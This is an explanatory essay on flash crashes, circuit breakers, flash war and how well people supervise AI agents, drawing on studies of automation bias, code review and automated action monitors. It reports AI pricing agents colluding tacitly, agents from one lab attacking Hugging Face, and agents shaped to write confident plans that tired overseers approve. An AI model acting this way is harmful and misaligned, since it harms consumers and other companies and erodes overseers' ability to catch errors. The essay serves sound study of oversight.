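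*Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun et al., 2018) later found a simpler cause for most of the events. In at least 60% of them, a single order accounted for the largest part of the price change. Suppose buyers want 1,000 shares at each of twelve prices, from $10.00 down to $9.89 in one-cent steps. An order to sell 12,000 shares at once uses up the demand at all twelve prices. The price ticks down eleven times and falls by about 1.1%, which meets the definition of a crash without any reaction from another trader. The paper also found that large orders were more common during financial crises, which would help explain why the events clustered then.

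Nobody can intervene within 650 milliseconds whichever explanation is right, but the explanations call for different remedies. Limits on order size would prevent many of the crashes that Braun and colleagues describe but would do little against crowding. Braun and colleagues also followed the next 100 trades after each event and found that prices tended to recover only in part.

### Circuit breakers since 2010

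American regulators concluded from the 2010 crash that all venues should pause trading in a share at the same time. PLANADVISER's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes the first version, a trial that stopped trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. According to Berman, it was triggered in about a dozen stocks in its first few months. Regulators later replaced it with price bands, which block trades too far from the share's recent average price. The limit is 5% either way for most large companies during the main part of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes on every exchange.

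A separate set of rules halts the whole stock market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops again at 13%. At 20%, the market closes for the day. These rules date from the aftermath of the 1987 crash, but in 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall, and that year's crash did not reach it.

The 7% threshold had its first real test in March 2020, when falls during the pandemic halted the market on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Trading resumed each time and the fall never reached 13%, though the index still finished about 12% lower on the 16th. During a pause in 2010, buyers had time to notice that shares were far too cheap, but a pause in 2020 could not remove the cause of the falls, which was a worsening pandemic. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm,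 though the exchanges were judging their own mechanism and nobody could observe the same days without it. In April 2025, new American tariffs led to a fall of about 6% in one day, just short of the 7% that triggers a halt.

Halts can also make matters worse by giving people a reason to sell early. An investor who expects trading to stop at a 7% loss may sell at 6%, and if enough others do the same, their selling triggers the halt. China's experience in January 2016 fits this "magnet effect". Its new rules paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 7 January the market fell 5% within a quarter of an hour, reopened 15 minutes later, and reached 7% in about two minutes. The authorities suspended the rules that evening, after four trading days. The economists Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing later showed in a model how prices can become more volatile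 near a threshold and so more likely to reach it. The two Chinese thresholds were also only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two American ones.

Stress can also spread from a halted market to one that remains open. On 24 August 2015, price bands halted trading in the United States almost 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Specialist traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying one and selling the other. They could not do this reliably when trading in the fund or some of those shares was paused, and many funds traded well below the value of their holdings.

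An exchange can reduce that problem within its own systems. CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, which documents its current automatic pause, explains that when a futures contract pauses, trading in the related options also pauses and resumes a few seconds after the futures do. Traders can use that time to enter, change or cancel orders. But an exchange can coordinate such a halt only among products it controls.

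### AI agents and prices that creep upwards

Financial authorities are now considering whether more capable AI would change this. In 2024, the International Monetary Fund recommended that authorities and exchanges consider whether AI-driven trading requires new or different circuit breakers. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that many firms might rely on similar models, leading them to take the same positions and sell at the same time. It also said trading systems could learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI.

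Experimental results are more mixed than these warnings. In a 2025 study, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, had language models repeat laboratory studies of herding, in which people trade on private information while seeing what others have done. The models followed the crowd less than people did and relied more on their own information, which would make bubbles less likely. But the models did herd when the researchers told them to maximise profit in situations where following others was the best strategy, and a trading firm would presumably give them the same instruction.

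Programs can also do harm without any sudden movement. In a 2020 study by the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello, pricing programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market and learned only from their own profits. Without communicating, they consistently charged more than firms would under competition. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both gradually returned to the high price. Each had learned that undercutting leads to retaliation. Human cartels hold together in the same way, but no one had instructed the programs to form one.

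That learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which would be impractical for a real shop. Language models need far fewer. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents based on them quickly reached high prices, and that seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. In 2025 Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found a similar result for simulated securities traders, which learned to trade less aggressively and shared higher profits. All of these markets are much simpler than real ones, so the rise in German petrol margins after sellers adopted pricing algorithms is better evidence that something like this happens outside a laboratory.

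A circuit breaker triggered by sudden changes will miss gradual harm. If prices rise by 0.1% a day, they are about 10.5% higher after 100 days but never trigger a rule that reacts to a 10% change in five minutes. There is plenty of time to intervene, but it is hard to detect the problem and decide what is wrong. American antitrust law generally requires an agreement between competitors, and programs that learn to avoid undercutting one another may not have made one. A regulator could therefore understand exactly how the high prices arose and still have no legal basis for acting.

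### Why a halt needs a common authority

The E-Mini pause worked in five seconds largely because CME Group controlled the only place to trade E-Minis. When its computers stopped trading, every firm lost the same five seconds. No firm could gain by ignoring the halt or had to trust its rivals to stop. This removes the prisoner's dilemma that firms face when they decide separately whether to keep a human check.

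The common authority can also undo harm. After the 2010 crash, the exchanges could cancel trades because both buyer and seller had accepted the exchanges' rules in advance. Without such rules, a seller who got a penny for a share would have had to find the buyer and ask for the share back.

Cryptocurrencies trade on many exchanges, with no mechanism for halting them all at once. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, prices fell sharply, and exchanges automatically sold the holdings of customers who had traded with borrowed money. Those sales pushed prices down further and triggered more sales. Traders lost positions worth about $19 billion in a day, according to the data company CoinGlass. Each exchange could have stopped its own trading, but its customers might then have been unable to sell while prices fell elsewhere. Binance, the largest exchange, later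 compensated some of its customers.

Complete authority to intervene is not enough. Knight had it over its router, and China's regulators had it over their stock market in 2016, where their rules seem to have made the panic worse. The halt also has to be safe. A five-second pause in share trading harms few people, but a pause in an automated power grid or hospital might do more damage than the fault that prompted it. The halts that designers propose for economies of AI agents therefore need exemptions for essential work. They also need an operator that can impose them on everyone.

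### Flash war

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, argues that autonomous weapons could cause a "flash war", in which opposing systems react to each other and escalate a conflict faster than commanders can control it. Militaries keep their programs secret, so neither side can test in advance how its systems will interact with the other's. Regulators were able to add circuit breakers to markets after 2010, but Scharre points out that no outside authority can pause a war. Gizmodo's *A New Digital World Is Emerging That's Too Fast for Us* reports that Johnson has a similar worry about cyber conflict, and describes a hypothetical clash between rival programs that brings down power or computer networks.

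In a simplified example, two countries have automated cyber-defences that answer each perceived attack one second later with a response 20% stronger. After one minute, the 60th response is about 56,000 times as strong as the original incident. If one country's leaders switch their system off after 30 seconds, they may stop the escalation, or they may leave the country undefended against an attack already under way. By contrast, a trader who pauses during a crash risks some profit, and other traders don't want to destroy the firm.

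One country can still limit the danger on its own by acting beforehand. If it sets its system to respond at 80% of the strength of an incoming attack, while the other side responds at 120%, each pair of responses multiplies the strength by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. After 30 pairs, the exchange has shrunk to about 29% of its original strength. The escalation dies out whenever the product of the two multipliers is below 1, so the 80% setting works as long as the other side's multiplier stays below 1.25. The drawback is a weaker reply to a deliberate attack, which an enemy who knew about the setting could exploit.

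A flash war seems less likely than a flash crash. Ships and aircraft need minutes or hours to reach their targets, so machine speed matters mostly in cyber operations and missile defence. Commanders also have strong reasons to avoid weapons that might start a war by accident, whereas a trading firm may accept an occasional loss in exchange for speed. But a country that expects its opponent's systems to strike first may decide that waiting for a commander is riskier than letting its own systems act without one.

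States have found ways to reduce accidental escalation without a common authority. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which messages between the leaders took hours to arrive, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963. A hotline works at human speed, so it could not interrupt the 60 responses in the example. Afterwards, though, one government could use it to explain that the first incident was a malfunction, before the other ordered something worse. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 could serve the same purpose, provided each side believes what the other reports.

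Agreed limits can take effect earlier. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement that required their warships to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other and banned simulated attacks. Each navy enforced the rules on its own captains, and the other could see whether they obeyed. Countries could similarly agree to keep autonomous ships and aircraft a certain distance apart. A limit on how strongly a cyber-defence system responds would be much harder to check, because it would exist only in secret software.

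The most destructive decisions can also stay at human speed. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement includes no way to verify compliance and does not bind other nuclear states. It also does not slow a conventional or cyber conflict that might lead to such a decision. But if both countries keep to it, a chain of automated responses cannot by itself launch a nuclear weapon. A leader would still have to decide, perhaps within minutes and on the basis of warnings from automated sensors.

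## Whether people can supervise AI agents in practice

Rules can reserve a decision for a person, but they can't ensure that the person is attentive or well informed. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people who monitor machines, mostly in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals. Software companies now provide more direct evidence, because many of their developers spend much of the day checking code written by AI agents.

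### The irony of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how engineers in industrial plants automate the work they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest, including rare emergencies that the machine cannot handle. The operators must then step in when the situation is hardest, even though they have had little recent practice and may not know what the machine has been doing. Better automation makes this worse, because the operators practise even less. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in operator training.

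Watching a machine is also hard in itself. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. This matters most for people on the loop, who have to notice faults without being prompted.

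People who supervise AI systems can also trust them too much, a problem called automation bias. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded breast X-rays using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* also describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

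Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop reading them properly. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary care clinicians responded to automatic reminders in their patients' records. With each additional reminder in a visit, the clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept one. If this compounds, three extra reminders cut the acceptance rate to about a third of its original level. The study was observational, and visits with many reminders may also have been more complicated. A tired overseer of AI agents is more likely to approve requests than to ignore them as the clinicians did, but in both cases the person has stopped judging each request on its merits.

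Evidence on loss of skill is more recent. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so AI may not explain the whole decline. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial on learning with 52 developers who had to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant later scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those without one. AI use may therefore both erode the skills of current overseers and keep future overseers from acquiring them.

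### How supervising agents may wear people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, combines findings like these to argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. A user has to do their own work and also judge whether each of the agent's steps is correct and safe. The agent produces plans and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so the user starts to approve them out of habit. The user also gets less practice at the underlying work, which makes later plans harder to judge.

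This could affect the agents too. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that a system did well, and may train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may produce agents that write plans that way, whether or not the plans are good. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility. Evidence for the other steps comes largely from different people doing different tasks, such as writing essays, and the argument would be stronger if somebody had followed the same overseers of agents for several years.

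One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to follow its plan as the agent carries it out. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as the agents change.

Their remedies fall into six groups: making overseers think before they approve, reserving their attention for decisions that need it, monitoring how well they supervise, training them, giving them breaks, and making sure they don't benefit from approving. Researchers have tested some of these, mostly without AI agents. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ways of presenting an AI system's advice. Designs that forced people to think, for instance by having them decide before seeing the advice,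 reduced overreliance more than explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that sells agents has some reason not to include them.

Planted errors have a longer history. Airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans to check whether staff notice them. This may also help staff find real weapons, because people tend to miss what they rarely see. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searching for a tool in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Errors in a reliable agent's work are just as rare, so people reviewing it may miss them too.

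Mitchell and colleagues propose two of the remedies themselves and report no test of either. An employer could track whether overseers still ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's style becomes more confident as its overseer tires. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tracking is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff for other purposes.

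### What developers do

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers, each lasting about an hour, in July and August 2025. Thirteen of the developers had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers.

The developers did much of their oversight before an agent started working. They listed things it must never delete, drafted a plan with it, and divided the task into pieces small enough to test. Once the agent was running, they rarely watched it, perhaps because small pieces finished quickly. One developer who had tried to correct an agent midway found that it did not get back on track, and preferred to stop it and start again.

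That left the review afterwards, which was hard because the developers had not written the code themselves. One of them wanted to make a very small change, such as to a font size, and needed quite a while to understand the code first. Whenever an agent fixed a fault, the developers felt they had to read everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts too. They relied on four shortcuts:

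- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the work.
- They accepted code that passed its tests, although tests cover only what somebody thought to test.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of the changes.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One had released a feature in a programming language that was new to him or her a month earlier.

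One developer also gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, which is weak reassurance if both tend to make the same mistakes. Some developers let agents run freely on prototypes, while one read and approved every line of code going into a larger system. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than people can check.

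Interviews show how people think they work, but not how many errors they miss. This group was also small, experienced and well resourced, and gave its agents short tasks. Agents that run for many hours may be harder to supervise. Passi is an author of both this study and the paper with Mitchell, which cites the study several times, so the two are not independent evidence for the same conclusion.

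### Review when output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses one mid-sized software company's records to study how code review changed as the volume of code grew. It covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double output per developer within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for others to review before the changes become part of the product.

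| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Typical (median) size | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company met its target, though AI may not explain all of the increase. After allowing for trends that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output per developer by about 46%. The company also had more active developers by the end, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

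These shares understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 afterwards. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, or ninefold. The number on which a reviewer commented also rose, from 39 to about 65. Reviewers as a group did a greater amount of careful work than before, but the number of pull requests grew much faster.

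The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Approval fatigue would produce these numbers, but the pattern does not prove that reviewers stopped paying attention, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

Quality did not visibly suffer. Developers withdrew a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were no more likely than others to be merged or rejected. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it suggests that automated review can replace some human review of ordinary code. But because the number of changes tripled, the number withdrawn also rose to about three times its earlier level. The share of changes withdrawn also would not reveal security flaws that nobody has found yet, or code that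 has become hard to maintain. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so other companies may see smaller gains.

The difference between AI and human work is less clear in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People usually reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of others. The median gap was about 8 percentage points, but it disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for much of it. Reviewers also made fewer comments per line on all kinds of changes, including those with no trace of AI.

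In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand the code they were reviewing, and 89% checked whether comments from an AI reviewer were valid. But a developer who learns what a change does from an AI system may miss whatever the system misses.

### Thirty thousand agents

The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic too. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that roughly 30,000 agents run at once on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In at least another 64%, Claude does large parts of the work under close human direction. No area the company measured is fully autonomous, by its own account.

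Supervising a task does not require reading each action. Anthropic counted more than a billion agent decisions in August. Spending five seconds on each would take about 1.4 million hours, or a month's work for some 8,700 full-time staff. Instead, an automated monitor checks every action before it happens. It blocked about one in 47,000 that month, or roughly 21,000 actions. Another system looks for problems afterwards, including ones that build up gradually across several agents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. It sends people about 50 cases a week. At that rate, they would need more than 11 years to see one case per agent.

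Anthropic could involve people more. If each action took five minutes, reviewers could examine all 21,000 blocked actions in about 1,800 hours, a month's work for 11 people. This would show how often the monitor blocks harmless actions, but they would also need to check a sample of allowed actions to find out what it misses.

Even when a monitor raises an alarm in time, somebody has to recognise its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI had signs of trouble in late May and an alert on 27 June, before its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI recognised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

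### What the law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it, and stop the system safely. Like the Act's other high-risk obligations, these duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

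The Act requires less of the organisations that use the systems. They must appoint overseers with suitable training and authority, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it does not clearly oblige them to follow the supplier's oversight measures. An employer could therefore buy a system with an excellent stop button but give its overseer too many cases to use the button well.

Many agents also fall outside Article 14, which applies only to high-risk systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk but does not list coding agents as high-risk in general. The law therefore mostly does not regulate the kind of oversight that researchers know most about.

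Where Article 14 does apply, agents may be hard to fit within its requirements. An automatic stop cannot cover dangers that nobody foresaw, and undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out. Once an agent has made a payment or published a document, there may be no such state.

Technical standards should eventually explain how to comply, but the draft on human oversight had not reached public consultation in early 2026. Nannini and colleagues add that the EU's AI Office had not published guidance specifically on agents by then. The standards bodies were aiming to finish the standards by the end of the year.

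A standard would be more useful if it included a test of whether oversight works, but such a test is hard to build for several interacting agents. Reid and colleagues explain that agents that are safe individually may fail together, so evaluators have to test the whole system. This is hard because agents may join or leave during use, they adapt to one another, and the same starting point can lead to different results. Existing methods rely on simplified simulations, so the tests differ greatly from real use. Including people makes testing even harder, because overseers behave differently when they are tired or know that someone is watching.

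Such a test would take a long time. Suppose that a group of agents causes serious harm in 2% of runs without an overseer and in 1% with one. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 2,300 runs of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If each run took a working day, the supervised runs alone would take one person more than nine years. Planting errors would be faster but would cover only the kinds of error the researchers thought of.

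In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry standards and shared protocols for agents, and research on their security and identity. In a paper published the same month, NIST asked how organisations should identify agents and control what each is authorised to do. This work could help an overseer find out whose agent took an action, but it does not measure how well people supervise agents.

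### Where people supervise fast systems well

People successfully supervise fast, dangerous systems in some fields. Air traffic controllers guide thousands of flights a day, and grid operators keep electricity supplies stable even though faults spread through power lines far faster than anyone can react. It helps that the tasks have clear limits, alarms are rare enough to deserve attention, and operators keep practising.

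Each air traffic controller is responsible for a limited block of airspace. If too many aircraft are due to enter it, traffic managers delay some on the ground. They meet the volume condition by reducing traffic rather than expecting the controller to work faster. Controllers also take regular breaks, which the experiments on attention support.

Machines take over when people have too little time to act. On a power grid, automatic relays disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second, and operators then have minutes to rebalance the supply. If two aircraft come dangerously close, their collision avoidance systems instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. In 2002, an air traffic controller gave one crew over Überlingen, Germany, an instruction that contradicted the system's. The crew obeyed the controller, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people. International rules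 now require pilots to follow the system in such a conflict. Good oversight can therefore include deciding in advance that people should not overrule the machine.

Alarms have to be both rare and reliable. Under a widely used guideline for industrial control rooms, an average of one alarm per operator every ten minutes is acceptable. By that standard, the AI overseer in an earlier example, which raised about 10,000 alarms a day, would need 70 operators on duty around the clock. But people can also wrongly take a lack of alarms to mean that nothing is wrong. In August 2003, alarm software failed at a power company in Ohio, and its operators did not realise for over an hour that they were no longer receiving warnings. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people.

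Practice addresses Bainbridge's irony. Airline pilots train for emergencies in simulators, and The Straits Times notes that they also sometimes fly by hand to maintain their skills. AI agents are harder to practise with because their tasks and failures vary more, and a new version may fail in new ways. Pilots also learned to work with automation over decades, and after some disasters.

Competition most directly threatens the limits on agents' tasks. Customers buy a general-purpose agent because it can do many things, and a company that restricts its agents may lose work to one that doesn't. In aviation, traffic managers make all airlines wait when the airspace is full, but nobody holds back agents' code when reviewers are busy. Reid and colleagues propose a similar control, a maximum load per reviewer, beyond which a company has to slow or pause some agents or add reviewers. A company that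 adopted this rule while its competitors did not would give up some speed.

Companies have reason to keep alarms rare, since false alarms waste employees' time. But they can reduce alarms cheaply by making a monitor less sensitive, and they may prefer that to paying for a more accurate one if the missed harm falls on outsiders.

Practice takes time from other work, but the lost output is limited. Suppose AI doubles a developer's output, and her employer has her work without it one day in ten. Her total output is then 5% lower than if she used AI every day. If AI makes her ten times as productive, the loss is 9%, and it can never exceed 10%. The benefit comes later, however, and may go to a competitor that hires her. Airlines are also tempted to save on training, but aviation authorities require all of them to keep their pilots in practice.
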